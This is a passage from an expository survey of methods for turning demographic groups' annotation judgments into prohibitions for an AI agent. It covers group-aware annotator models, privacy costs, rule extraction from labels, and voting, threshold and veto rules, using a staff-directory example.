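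During training, the model uses what Gupta and colleagues call gradient routing. Each label adjusts the shared text layers, the parts for the annotator's group and the parts for the group the comment is about, and leaves all other parts unchanged. If a White annotator labels a comment about Latinx people, for example, the label changes the parts for White annotators and Latinx targets, but not those for Latinx annotators. The majority's labels therefore can't directly overwrite what the model has learned about a minority's judgments. But they still shape the shared layers, and White annotators supplied 76% of the labels in the main experiment.

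When the model meets a new text, it predicts the judgment of every annotator group and combines the predictions using group weights. The weight π(a, t) is the share of influence that group a has over texts about group t, and the weights for each target group add up to 1:

P(y | x, t) = Σ_a π(a, t) f(y | x, a, t).

The system chooses the label with the higher total. In their experiments, Gupta and colleagues gave all the weight to the group that matched the target, so π(a, t) was 1 when a = t and 0 otherwise. If the directory agent's model predicted every group correctly, these weights would give the ban a score of 0.9, while weights proportional to each group's share of the pool would give it 0.27.

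Because the weights are applied only at this stage, a developer can change them without retraining the model, and an outside reviewer with access could test how many decisions depend on them. The weights can also favour a privileged group, as Gupta and colleagues warn, and the formula doesn't show how to choose the right ones.

### What the 2026 model catches and misses

The main test used Measuring Hate Speech, a dataset of comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) reports 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators, with an average of 2.7 labels per comment. Because people labeled which groups each comment targets, researchers can test predictions of a group's judgment without adding the errors of an automatic target detector.

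Gupta and colleagues' method is intended for minorities, but they left out the smallest ones in their test data. They used four racial groups and excluded Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander people because some pairings of annotator and target had too few examples.

They scored each model by F1, which combines recall (the share of toxic comments that the model flags) with precision (the share of flagged comments that are toxic). Macro-F1 averages the scores across groups, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

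| Model | Macro-F1 | Recall, Asian | Recall, Black | Recall, Latinx | Recall, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts for annotator and target groups | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Annotator's group described in the text | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| One head per target group, no annotator information | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The new model beat both alternatives for every group. The alternative in the second row adapts the 2023 method but omits the survey answers, which had produced about half of that method's improvement. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the new model would beat the full 2023 method.

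The best model still missed 47% of the toxic comments in the Asian group, 45% in the Latinx group and 30% in the Black group. An action filter with the same error rates would wrongly permit between a third and a half of the actions that some groups forbid, though this is an extrapolation, since the experiment tested only comments. A more capable text encoder, RoBERTa, raised the macro-F1 to 0.70.

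The figures for smaller groups are also based on few judgments. The data contain 7,825 cases of a White annotator judging a comment about White people, but only 621 of an Asian annotator judging a comment about Asian people. About a fifth of those, or 124, would fall in the test set. Even if all 124 were toxic, a recall of 0.53 would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. The paper's margin of 0.01 is much smaller because it measures only variation between training runs. The difference between Asian and Latinx recall may therefore be due to chance, although the improvement of 11 points over the text-description model for Asian people is probably real.

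Gupta and colleagues also tested whether it helps to preserve disagreement within a group. They trained one version of their model on a single majority label per group and another on every individual label. The second had a slightly higher macro-F1 (0.65 compared with 0.64), but recall for Asian, Black and Latinx people was identical. This is probably because, with fewer than three labels per comment, most comments had at most one annotator from any of these groups. Members of a group do disagree, for instance about reclaimed slurs, but these data have too few labels per comment to show much of that disagreement.

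A deployed system also has to work out whom a text targets. When Gupta and colleagues replaced human judgments of the target with those of an automatic detector, the best model's macro-F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.59, and its recall for Latinx people fell from 0.55 to 0.44. The detector identified the right group for 81% of comments about Asian people, 82% of those about Latinx people and 87% of those about Black people. These rates may be optimistic because they cover the whole dataset, apparently including comments the detector was trained on.

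The direction of the detector's errors matters as much as their number, because they tend to shift the decision from the targeted minority to the majority. When the detector misidentified the target of a comment about one of these three groups, it labeled the target as White people 83% of the time. Under matching weights, the predicted judgment of White annotators then decides the case.

Detecting who would be harmed is probably harder for actions than for comments. A hateful comment usually mentions the people it attacks or uses a word associated with them, but a directory entry that contains a transgender employee's former name looks like any other entry.

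### The ecological fallacy

These models assume that knowing someone's group helps to predict that person's judgment. This assumption can lead to the ecological fallacy, which is inferring how an individual behaves from how their group behaves on average. For example, White annotators may be more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, but Orlikowski and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this doesn't mean every White annotator is more likely to do so.

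That may be why group layers did not significantly improve Orlikowski and colleagues' model of individual annotators. They acknowledged that testing one attribute at a time ignores how race or education might change the effect of gender. They also noted that the comments covered toxicity in general, and they would expect group layers to help more if the comments often referred to the groups being modelled.

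The 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues combined demographic attributes, but this improved predictions mainly for annotators whose combination was unique. If a dataset contains only one Black woman aged 60 to 64 with a doctorate, that description identifies her as well as her name would, so a model can learn her individual rating habits and may learn nothing about Black women in general.

A footnote by Fleisig and colleagues suggests their model may have benefited in the same way. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of survey and demographic answers belonged to more than one annotator. They split the data by comment, and each annotator had rated about 20 comments, so almost everyone in the test set must also have appeared in the training set. Some of the fall in error from 0.88 to 0.69 may therefore have come from recognising individuals.

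This could also reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Orlikowski and colleagues found that an annotator's ID was much more useful than demographic details, but in the 2023 experiment by Fleisig and colleagues, adding IDs to the text raised the error to 0.92, worse than using the comment alone. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that their language model made poor use of arbitrary labels. A detailed description in English could distinguish one annotator from another, as an ID does, in a form that the model handled better.

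The improvement can't come entirely from recognizing individual annotators, though. Fleisig and colleagues trained another version using only three facts about each annotator: their race, which social media they used and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. Its error was 0.79, about halfway between the versions with no information and with full information. On average, 31 annotators shared each combination of answers, but some combinations were so common that a typical annotator shared theirs with several hundred others, so these facts can't identify anyone. But one of the three facts is an opinion about toxicity, so this result is only partly evidence about demographic groups.

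In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argue that the 2023 study found nothing because it gave every annotator a separate head with only about 20 labels to learn from. Their model represents each annotator by a combination of up to about eight attributes. It moves two annotators' representations closer together when they agree about a text and further apart when they don't. On hate speech it reached an F1 of 0.725, compared with 0.608 for a model with separate heads and no demographic information.

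That result is weaker than it looks, because Zhang and Çöltekin divided their data by text. Annotators could therefore appear in both training and testing, and a detailed profile could again act as an ID. The advantage also depended on the text encoder. With RoBERTa, their model scored 0.710 on hate speech, while a simple model trained on majority labels, without annotator information, scored 0.702. They also warn against reading much into scores for small groups, since the hate speech test included only 64 labels from non-binary annotators.

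Cai and Zafarani ran a stricter test on the Measuring Hate Speech data, in which neither the comments nor the annotators in the test set had appeared in training. Demographic information raised the probability that their best model ranked a randomly chosen hateful example above a non-hateful one from 87.07% to 87.39%. Shuffling the demographic details among annotators removed the benefit, which suggests that these details carry some information about people the model has never encountered. The gains were concentrated in disputed comments, and the information sometimes made predictions worse when annotators agreed. *Demographic Features for Annotation-Aware Classification* (2025) also found the largest improvement on disputed examples, in a dataset about sexism.

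### Why a group's average can still be worth estimating

A prohibition doesn't require the system to know what each transgender employee thinks. It requires a reasonable estimate of how many of them would object. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain why demographic information can be nearly useless for predicting individuals and still improve that estimate. They divide a person's judgment of a text into three parts:

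judgment = baseline + group deviation + individual remainder.

The baseline is how people in general would judge the text, and the group deviation is how far people with a given demographic profile tend to depart from it. The remainder is everything personal, which no demographic model can predict. When researchers compare a predicted average with the real average of n people, the expected squared error is

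(error in the predictable parts) + σ²/n,

where σ² is the variance of the personal remainder. The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not.

Suppose a model predicts that 80% of transgender staff would forbid publication, when the real figure is 90%. This mistake adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the model's expected squared error. If the model is tested on one person's judgment, variation between people adds another 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which hides the mistake. If it is tested on the average judgment of 25 people, that variation adds only 0.09 / 25 = 0.0036, and the mistake is easy to detect. A test on individuals could therefore show almost no difference between this model and a better one, even though the difference could decide whether the agent publishes the name.

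Wang and colleagues found this pattern in three datasets with an average of about 9 to 81 labels per text. When they prompted existing language models, adding the annotator's profile and asking the model to reason about it barely changed accuracy for individuals (from 58.7% to 58.8%), but it reduced the squared error of group averages from 0.263 to 0.235. In models trained on the datasets, adding this information lowered accuracy for individuals from 58.3% to 56.5%, while the error for groups improved from 0.198 to 0.181.

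The biggest improvement, however, was in predicting the average of all annotators, which isn't the figure that a minority needs. Part of that gain may come simply from more varied answers. A model given no information about the annotators receives the same input for each of them and may give nearly the same yes or no every time. If the answers are identical, their average can't match that of a divided public, and almost any variation would help. Wang and colleagues show that part of the benefit comes from predicting group deviations, but predictions of group averages improved only modestly.

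They also found that no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. But this kind of percentage depends on a group's size, so it can make a small group's strong objection look unimportant. In the directory example, where transgender people make up 10% of the pool, being transgender explains about 22% of the variation in who would forbid publication. If they made up 1%, it would explain about 3%, even though 90% of them would still object.

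The same problem may affect models that learn which attributes to use. *Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiADEM, which learns an importance weight for each demographic attribute. Its training penalises errors in how much disagreement it predicts for each item. On DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, its predictions correlated with actual disagreement at 0.75. Race and age received the largest weights. But an attribute that matters greatly to 1% of annotators accounts for little of the total disagreement, so this kind of training does little to increase its weight. Accurately predicting how much people will disagree also doesn't establish that the affected group is the one objecting.

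Cai and Zafarani's approach could fail for a similar reason. Their model first makes a prediction from the text alone, and a gate allows demographic information to change it mainly when that prediction is uncertain. In the directory example, overall support for a ban is 27%, so a well-calibrated model would be fairly uncertain and the gate would probably let demographic information through. If transgender people made up 1% of the pool and only 2% of everyone else objected, overall support for a ban would be 2.9%, and the model would be confident that publication was acceptable. The gate would then tend to block the demographic information that could have revealed transgender people's objection.

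Using separate parts of a model for different groups avoids this failure. Xu and colleagues built a model with several specialised subnetworks and a routing component that selects two or three of them for each judgment, based partly on the annotator's demographics. On the toxicity ratings, it predicted every demographic group's judgments better than the rival models did. It did less well on DICES, where demographics predicted little. The model also learns an embedding for each annotator, so its success can't be credited to group information alone.

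### The privacy cost of knowing who objected

All of these methods need annotators to disclose demographic information. *GRASP* (2023), an analysis of disagreement between groups, describes the precautions taken in collecting two of the field's datasets. Annotators described themselves, signed a consent form, could choose "Prefer not to answer" for any demographic question and could leave at any time. The researchers collected the data anonymously.

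Removing names offers limited protection when a profile is detailed, because many of the details that help predict a person's judgments also help identify them. The footnote that casts doubt on the 2023 model's results also matters for privacy, since more than nine in ten of the profiles in that dataset each belonged to only one person. A colleague who knew an annotator's age, race, education, politics and religion might be able to find that person's answers, including their sexual orientation or whether they are transgender.

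One remedy is to collect less demographic information. Fleisig and colleagues' three-question version matched the accuracy of their full set of demographic questions without asking about gender identity or sexual orientation. But without those answers, the system couldn't identify transgender annotators, so it couldn't predict how transgender people as a group would judge. Fleisig and colleagues suggest asking questions whose answers correlate with group membership without confirming it. This would give annotators some privacy but make it less certain who belongs to the group. They also warn that such substitutes may distort the data.

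The model by Gupta and colleagues needs only each annotator's group, with no ID or survey. This is an improvement, but group membership may be the most sensitive fact recorded about a transgender annotator. Fleisig and colleagues note that in places where a group faces persecution, its members may not be able to identify themselves safely. Even elsewhere, the people most at risk may be the most likely to choose "Prefer not to answer". The prediction would then be based on the members who feel safest, and could understate how many in the group would forbid an action that exposes its members.

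The company behind the directory could avoid asking its own staff by recruiting transgender annotators elsewhere. It would still have to recognise when an entry affects a transgender person, and an agent that searched personnel files for signs of a transition would itself invade that person's privacy. A safer design would link the affected group to a type of action, such as publishing a first name that the employee hasn't confirmed. The agent would then have to ask every employee to confirm their name before publishing it, which would slow down the directory, but the agent wouldn't have to guess who is transgender.

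## Recovering written rules from a group's labels

Transgender staff can read a rule against publishing unconfirmed first names and say what is wrong with it. If an annotator model instead gives a directory entry a predicted score of 0.41, nobody can tell from the score which feature of the entry produced it, so nobody can object that the model relied on the wrong one.

Asking annotators to explain every label would make labelling far more expensive, and psychologists have found that people often misreport how they reached a decision. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, by Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, describes a way to infer the rules from the labels alone. The method fits a small Annotator Policy Model to the labels of one person or group and produces a readable list of the conditions under which that person or group calls a text unsafe.

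### From labels to rules

An encoder first turns each text into a row of ones and zeros showing which concepts from a fixed vocabulary appear in it. To build the vocabulary, Oesterling and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o list the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and chatbot responses. They then merged similar items, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts, about ten of which apply to an average text. The concepts are meant to be factual, so "weaponry" records that a text mentions weapons but not whether the mention is harmful. Every annotator's model uses the same encoding, so a difference between two models should reflect how the annotators judged the text rather than differences in encoding.

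A learning algorithm then looks for concepts that predict the annotator's "unsafe" labels. One version gives each concept a weight of zero or more and adds the weights up. The other is easier to read and takes the form of an "or of ands":

unsafe = (concept 1) or (concept 2 and concept 3) or (concept 4 and concept 5 and concept 6) or …

Each bracket is a rule, and a text that matches any one rule is forbidden. For example, the rules fitted to GPT-4o's own labels include "weaponry" by itself and "substances and drug consumption methods" together. A text that mentions weaponry is therefore unsafe under this policy, whatever else it contains.

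Both versions treat a text as safe unless it contains something that counts against it, and neither can use the absence of a concept as evidence. If f(x) is the current verdict on text x, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, adding a rule R changes the verdict to "f(x) or R(x)", so a new rule can change a verdict from safe to unsafe but never from unsafe to safe. Oesterling and colleagues chose this design because people call a text unsafe for something it contains, but don't call a text safe because it mentions a harmless topic such as food.

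The design suits prohibitions, which should hold whatever else is true of the action, but it makes exceptions awkward. A rule can't end with "unless the employee agreed", so the developer has to add missing consent to the vocabulary as a separate concept, such as "name not confirmed by the employee".

### Checking the rules against known annotators

To test whether the method recovers real differences, Oesterling and colleagues created two artificial annotators by giving GPT-4o extra instructions. "Alice" treated weapons as safe and "Bob" treated drugs as safe. As expected, the concepts that appeared only in Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those that appeared only in Bob's all concerned weapons. This test was easy because each instruction matched a whole family of concepts in the vocabulary.

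They also fitted rules to the labels of five language models and to each dataset's original labels, then compared the rules' outputs with the labels on new texts. The BeaverTails texts were about drugs, weapons and banned substances. They applied the same vocabulary to WildGuardMix, a second, broader safety dataset.

| Source of the labels | BeaverTails: accuracy | BeaverTails: unsafe texts caught | WildGuardMix: accuracy | WildGuardMix: unsafe texts caught |
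|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 78% | 76% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 75% | 77% | 62% |
| Qwen2-7B | 71% | 53% | 79% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73% | 47% | 80% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 72% | 77% | 55% |
| Original labels | 91% | 88% | 77% | 62% |

The paper's abstract reports accuracy above 80%, but the written rules exceeded 80% for only two of the five language models, and only on BeaverTails. For a prohibition, the share of unsafe texts caught matters more than accuracy. The rules fitted to Qwen3-4B missed 53% of the BeaverTails texts that the model had labelled unsafe. If rules for an agent's actions missed as much, which is an extrapolation, the action filter would permit about half of what the annotator forbids.

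A rule can also predict labels well because it captures something that merely accompanies the annotator's real reason. To check for this, Oesterling and colleagues took texts that an annotator had called unsafe and had GPT-4o edit them as little as possible so that the rules no longer applied. If the rules captured the annotator's real reason, the annotator should now call the edited texts safe. The annotator's labels matched the rules on a majority of the edited texts.

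That result is encouraging, though some of the edits changed far more than one concept. In one example, advice on shipping a bomb became advice on shipping a gift, and any annotator would change their verdict on that, whatever they had objected to in the original. In another, GPT-4o kept instructions for making a petrol bomb and added a note calling them fictional, and the annotator, also GPT-4o, then labelled them safe. The edit test used only language models as annotators. To repeat it with people, researchers would have to ask the same people to label the edited texts as well.

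### Misunderstandings, ambiguities and values

The human judgments came from DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 American raters, who each judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. This produced 43,050 judgments. Most projects collect only three to five per conversation. The raters answered detailed questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" marked the reply as unsafe.

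Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 raters from their analysis for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Oesterling and colleagues report on all 123 and mention no exclusions, so some of the individual rules they found may describe raters who weren't reading the conversations.

For these conversations, they used a vocabulary of 54 concepts, some of which specify who did what, such as "user: seeking validation or permission" and "model: changing the subject". They fitted rules to each rater's labels and to those of trust-and-safety experts, then looked for rules found for a rater but not for the experts.

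Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user behaved badly, even though the chatbot answered well. The instructions were to judge only the chatbot's reply, so Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a misunderstood task. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The policy didn't clearly cover either case, so they treat both as ambiguities. Developers should respond to misunderstandings by improving the instructions and to ambiguities by clarifying the policy's wording. If people understand the task and the policy and still disagree, the developer has to decide whose values to follow.

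The algorithm finds the rule on which people differ, but a researcher has to decide which of these explanations fits, and the same complaint can be explained in different ways. For example, one rule that distinguished Millennial raters from older ones covered a conversation in which a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot replied kindly, then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Oesterling and colleagues present this as a difference of values, although they had classed individual raters' objections to changing the subject as an ambiguity. They acknowledge that the boundary between the two is often unclear, since clarifying a policy usually means choosing between values.

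*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines an error as a label that results from carelessness, misunderstood instructions or trouble with the interface. It cites an estimate that pure error explains fewer than 25% of the disagreements in two datasets of people's preferences between AI responses. The definition is sensible, but you can't tell from a label alone what caused it.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical diagnostic for whether labels are consistent with everyone estimating one shared truth or with structured differences between individuals. This should help to distinguish random carelessness from stable opinions. It might not expose a misread instruction, because a person will probably apply the same misreading throughout. A more direct check would be to clarify the instruction and ask the same people again. Misreadings should then mostly disappear,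 and differences of values should remain.

Expert labels do not reliably settle the question either. They differed from the raters' majority on 34% of the conversations, usually because the experts saw a danger and the majority did not. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* examines these disagreements and argues against treating the expert labels as ground truth.

Some differences between groups' labels are hard to explain as mistakes. In a conversation described in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. 70% of Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Carelessness is unlikely to produce such a gap, and the chatbot's reply gave raters something to object to. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against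 Black Americans explains the gap.

### Comparing two groups' rules

To compare groups, Oesterling and colleagues take the majority label within each group, fit rules to it, and set aside the rules that both groups share. The remaining rules may still not reflect a real disagreement, because an algorithm can often cover the same conversations with differently worded rules. They therefore calculate what they call the unique rule contribution (URC). For groups A and B,

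URC(A, B) = U / D.

D is the number of conversations that A calls unsafe and B calls safe. U is the number of those conversations covered by a rule found only in A's model and by no shared rule. The URC is U/D, so if D is 40 and U is 24, the URC is 0.6. A URC of 1 means that A's unique rules account for all the conversations that A calls unsafe and B calls safe.

Because the formula counts only disputed conversations, a unique rule that applied to every conversation, and so forbade everything, could score close to 1. A developer would also need to know how often the rule blocks replies that group A accepts.

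Oesterling and colleagues similarly compared each group's rules with rules fitted to the majority label of all raters. Most groups had rules covering conversations that the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. The rules covered a smaller share of these disagreements for women and for Gen Z, White and college-educated raters. These were the largest groups in their categories, so their views had already shaped the majority's rules.

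The evidence for any particular group's rule is weaker. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, *GRASP* measured agreement in the same data at only 0.145 among Asian raters and 0.215 among Latinx raters, the most cohesive racial group. It found no significant pattern by age, which casts some doubt on the Millennial rule, although Millennials could differ on a few conversations without affecting the overall figures. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) also found large differences between individuals of the same race and gender, and concluded that reliable comparisons between groups need larger datasets.

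Readers can't always tell from a rule what the group objected to, either. One rule for college-educated raters combined false claims, coordinated misinformation, a user discussing a possible action and a model refusing to answer. It matched a conversation in which the chatbot appeared to recommend tea for a cough. Someone who saw only the rule would be unlikely to guess that the raters objected to medical advice.

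Still, pooled results can hide a group's shared standard. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, describe a test of whether a language model can replace one annotator on a panel without substantially reducing the panel's agreement. They warn that a model can pass when all annotators are pooled even though its labels conflict with those of a smaller group, and they propose running the test separately within each group. A developer should likewise check a group's written rules against that group's own labels.

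### Adding a group's rules to the majority's policy

Because rules can only add bans, Oesterling and colleagues propose appending the unique rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's policy. In the directory example, this could protect the transgender employee where a proportional jury would not. Since 90% of transgender annotators would forbid publishing a former name, their group's majority label is "forbid". One rule learned from that label would block the action, no matter how small the group is.

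Suppose the majority's policy for the directory agent forbids only the publication of home addresses, and the labels of transgender annotators yield two more rules:

- The action publishes a first name, and the employee hasn't confirmed that name.
- The request mentions a former name.

The first rule captures the objection. The second comes from annotators who judged the request instead of the agent's action, as some DICES raters did.

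| What the agent does | Majority's policy | With the first rule added | With the second rule added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a former name while compiling the directory | Permits | Forbids | Permits |
| Declines a manager's request for a colleague's former name | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Deletes a former name at the employee's request | Permits | Permits | Forbids |

The second rule wrongly stops the agent from protecting the employee and from correcting her file, both of which transgender staff would accept. Adding another rule can't fix this, because rules never lift a ban. Someone has to read the list and either delete the rule or narrow it, for instance by adding "and the action reveals that name". This review is possible because the rules are written down, and it becomes more important as more groups gain the power to add bans.

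A group's rules cover only some of its objections, so Oesterling and colleagues overstate their case when they say that appending rules would account for everything any demographic group flags as harmful. They also did not test a combined policy, so it's unclear how many acceptable replies such a policy would block.

### Objections that never become a rule

Fitting rules to a group's majority label repeats the original problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent is about to list everyone's pronouns, and 30% of transgender annotators have not come out at work. If 90% of them would forbid the listing, along with 10% of the other transgender annotators, support for a ban within the group is

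0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

The group's majority label is then "acceptable", and the method learns no rule. Something similar may happen in the DICES data. *GRASP* found unusually high agreement among White men and unusually low agreement among White women, so a single set of rules for White raters combines two different patterns. The dataset also divides raters only into men and women, so it can't yield rules for transgender people as a group.

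An objection also can't become a rule if the vocabulary has no concept for it. The 54 concepts used for DICES include killing and hate speech but not lynching or racial terror, so the model can't directly represent what many Black raters presumably saw in the lynching conversation. If a concept is too broad, the rule can forbid too much. The closest match for a former name is "disclosure of personal identifying information", and a rule based on that alone would forbid the entire staff directory.

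*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) derives principles from people's choices without a fixed vocabulary. A language model sees pairs of responses, with the one an annotator preferred marked, and proposes principles that would explain the choice. The algorithm then groups similar principles, tests how well each one reproduces the annotators' choices and keeps the best. In one experiment, principles derived from 30 choices by people born in one region favoured concise answers, while those derived from 80 choices by people born in another often favoured detail. Each set helped reproduce its own group's choices but not the other's, although there were too few data to test either set on new choices.

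This approach could in principle produce a rule about former names, but its default settings discard any principle that applies to less than 10% of the data, which would almost always exclude a prohibition on a rare action. Findeis and colleagues also warn that several sets of principles may explain the same choices equally well, and that a good fit doesn't prove the annotators used any of them. The same caution applies to Annotator Policy Models. Before a company adopts a rule in the name of its transgender staff, it should ask them whether they agree.

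## From group judgments to a ban: averages, thresholds and vetoes

If 90% of transgender staff and 20% of everyone else would forbid publishing a former name, a developer still needs a decision rule to turn those judgments into one verdict on whether the agent may publish it. Most proposals use one of five rules or a mixture of them. Let p_g be the share of group g that would forbid an action, w_g that group's share of the population, and K the number of groups.

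### Five decision rules

The population average forbids an action when

Σ_g w_g p_g > 0.5.

For the former name, the sum is 27%, as before, so the agent may publish it. Equal weighting gives every group the same say, whatever its size, and forbids when

(1/K) Σ_g p_g > 0.5.

This gives (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, which is enough for a ban. But the result depends on how the developer divides people into groups. If "everyone else" is split into two groups, men and women who are not transgender, and 20% of each would forbid publication, the average falls to (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 ≈ 0.43, which is too low for a ban, even though nobody has changed their mind.

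The developer could instead let the affected group, A, decide alone. The rule is then p_A > 0.5, which 90% easily satisfies. Gupta and colleagues applied a version of this rule by giving all the weight π(a, t) to the group that a text targeted. The rule works only if the system correctly identifies who would be harmed.

A group threshold avoids that problem by letting any group forbid an action once enough of its members object:

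max_g p_g ≥ τ.

The former name stays out of the directory at any threshold τ up to 0.9. But groups the action doesn't affect can also forbid it. If transgender staff want the directory to list pronouns and 60% of some other group object, a threshold of 0.5 wrongly bans the listing.

The last rule compares actions instead of judging them one at a time. Let u_g(a) = 1 − p_g(a) be the share of group g that accepts action a. The agent chooses the action that maximises

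min_g u_g(a),

the score of whichever group likes that action least. Publishing the name scores 0.1, because only 10% of transgender staff accept it. Suppose that 95% of them and 85% of everyone else accept asking the employee first. Asking scores 0.85, so the agent asks. But if the employee is on leave and the only alternative is a blank entry, which just 5% of everyone else accept, then the blank entry scores at most 0.05 and the agent publishes the name. Maximising the worst-off group's score therefore isn't a prohibition. It becomes one if the developer adds a floor, so that the agent may take no action whose score is 1 − τ or less, and this is the group threshold again in another form.

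| Rule | Result for publishing the name | Verdict | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population average | 27% would forbid | Permits | Lowering the bar from 50% to 25% |
| Equal weight per group | 55% would forbid | Forbids | Splitting everyone else into two groups |
| Affected group decides | 90% would forbid | Forbids | Misidentifying the affected group |
| Any group above a threshold | 90% would forbid | Forbids | Setting the threshold above 90% |
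| Worst-off group's score | 10% accept | Avoided if the agent can ask | Having only a worse alternative |

### Why extra weight is not a veto

However much weight the affected group has in an average, other people's views can still offset its objection unless the weight is so large that those views no longer matter. Suppose that transgender staff have a group weight of v, everyone else has 1 − v, and a share x of everyone else supports the ban. The score is

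0.9v + (1 − v)x.

With equal weights, this is 0.55 when x is 20% and 0.475 when x is 5%. In the second case, the agent would publish the name because people who aren't harmed by publication had become less concerned about it. For the ban to hold without any outside support, v must exceed 56%. If only 80% of transgender staff supported the ban, v would have to exceed 62.5%.

A veto removes x from the calculation. If p_A alone decides, or if one group's objection is enough, no degree of indifference elsewhere can lift the ban. This makes a veto a constraint on what the agent may do, where a weighted average is a trade-off between groups. (Whether a group ought to have this power is a moral question that the formulas don't settle.)

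Lowering the threshold for the population average is a poor substitute. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study which options a society should consent to when its members disagree. They accept that the right level of approval varies, with some settings demanding 90% and others only 40%, but they note that the same count of approvals can reflect either scattered dislike or the shared objection of a cohesive minority. If transgender people made up 1% of the population, total support for the ban would be 20.7%, compared with 20% if they supported it at the same rate as everyone else. A threshold low enough to catch that difference would also forbid almost anything that a fifth of people mildly dislike.

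Dong and colleagues also prove that thresholds are the only rules with four properties: they judge each option independently of the others, treat all voters alike, treat equally placed options alike, and never withdraw consent because one more voter approves. A developer who wants to judge actions one at a time and still protect a minority must therefore give up one of the other three properties. If the developer lets the affected group decide, the rule no longer treats all voters alike.

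### The price of vetoes

Every group with a veto is another source of wrongful bans. Suppose that ten groups can each forbid an action and that the system wrongly predicts an objection from each of them for 5% of acceptable actions. If the errors are independent, the share of acceptable actions that the agent can't take is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or 40%.

With twenty groups, it is 64%. To keep the total at 5% with ten groups, each group's error rate would have to be about 0.5%.

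*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) reaches a related result for parties that use their vetoes deliberately. In its model, a party gains b if nobody blocks a proposal, and secures s by blocking it. If the party believes that each of the other N − 1 parties will independently hold back with probability q, it should hold back only when

b q^(N−1) ≥ s.

With 29 parties and q = 1/2, the benefit of letting the proposal through must be about 270 million times the value of blocking it. The paper notes that communication and correlated expectations can change this. The game might describe community representatives who know that others also hold vetoes, but it doesn't describe annotators who label examples.

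The 40% figure assumes that the errors are independent, which they probably aren't. Most models that predict several groups' judgments share the layers that read the text, so a misreading in those layers can produce a false objection from every group at once. The share of acceptable actions banned could range from 5%, if the errors for all ten groups fell on the same actions, to 50%, if they never overlapped. If shared misreadings produced false objections from all ten groups to 2% of acceptable actions, and independent errors brought each group's total to 5%, about 28% of acceptable actions would be banned.

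Correlated errors reduce wrongful bans, but they make the vetoes less useful as backups for one another. Suppose an action harms two groups and the system misses each group's objection 30% of the time. It misses both objections 9% of the time if the errors are independent and 30% of the time if they are identical.

A higher threshold reduces wrongful bans but weakens protection. In the table's example, the system estimates each group's view from ten randomly chosen members. The table shows what happens to an acceptable action that 30% of every group would forbid, and how often the system detects objections that 60% or 90% of a group really hold.

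| Objectors needed out of ten | One group wrongly forbids | At least one of ten groups wrongly forbids | Detects an objection held by 60% | Detects an objection held by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 4.7% | 38% | 63% | 99.8% |
| Seven | 1.1% | 10% | 38% | 98.7% |
| Eight | 0.2% | 2% | 17% | 93.0% |

Raising the threshold from six to eight almost eliminates wrongful bans and barely weakens the ban on former names, since nearly all transgender staff support that ban. But the system now misses most objections held by a smaller majority of a group.

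A developer could raise the bar only where the estimates are noisy. In a group with 100 sampled members, a bar of 51 objectors makes a wrongful ban of this kind extremely unlikely, and the system detects an objection shared by 60% of the group about 97% of the time. With ten sampled members and a bar of eight, it detects an equally common objection only 17% of the time. This adjustment is statistically sensible, but it sets the highest bar for the groups that are hardest to recruit. The developer could instead lower the bar when an estimate is uncertain, which would favour small groups but block more acceptable actions. Collecting more labels from the hard-to-recruit groups is the only remedy that reduces both missed objections and wrongful bans.

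### Vetoes that a group has to ration

A group could have a limited veto that blocks only the options it likes least. Dong and colleagues call their version the disapproval veto core. A coalition that makes up a share s of the voters can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and each prefers more than 1 − s of the available options to it. Roughly, a tenth of the voters can block an option that they all rank in their bottom tenth. They cite a 1981 result by the economist Hervé Moulin that no rule can give coalitions more power than this without sometimes leaving nothing permitted. For example, if ten equal groups could each block more than a tenth of the options, together they could block them all.

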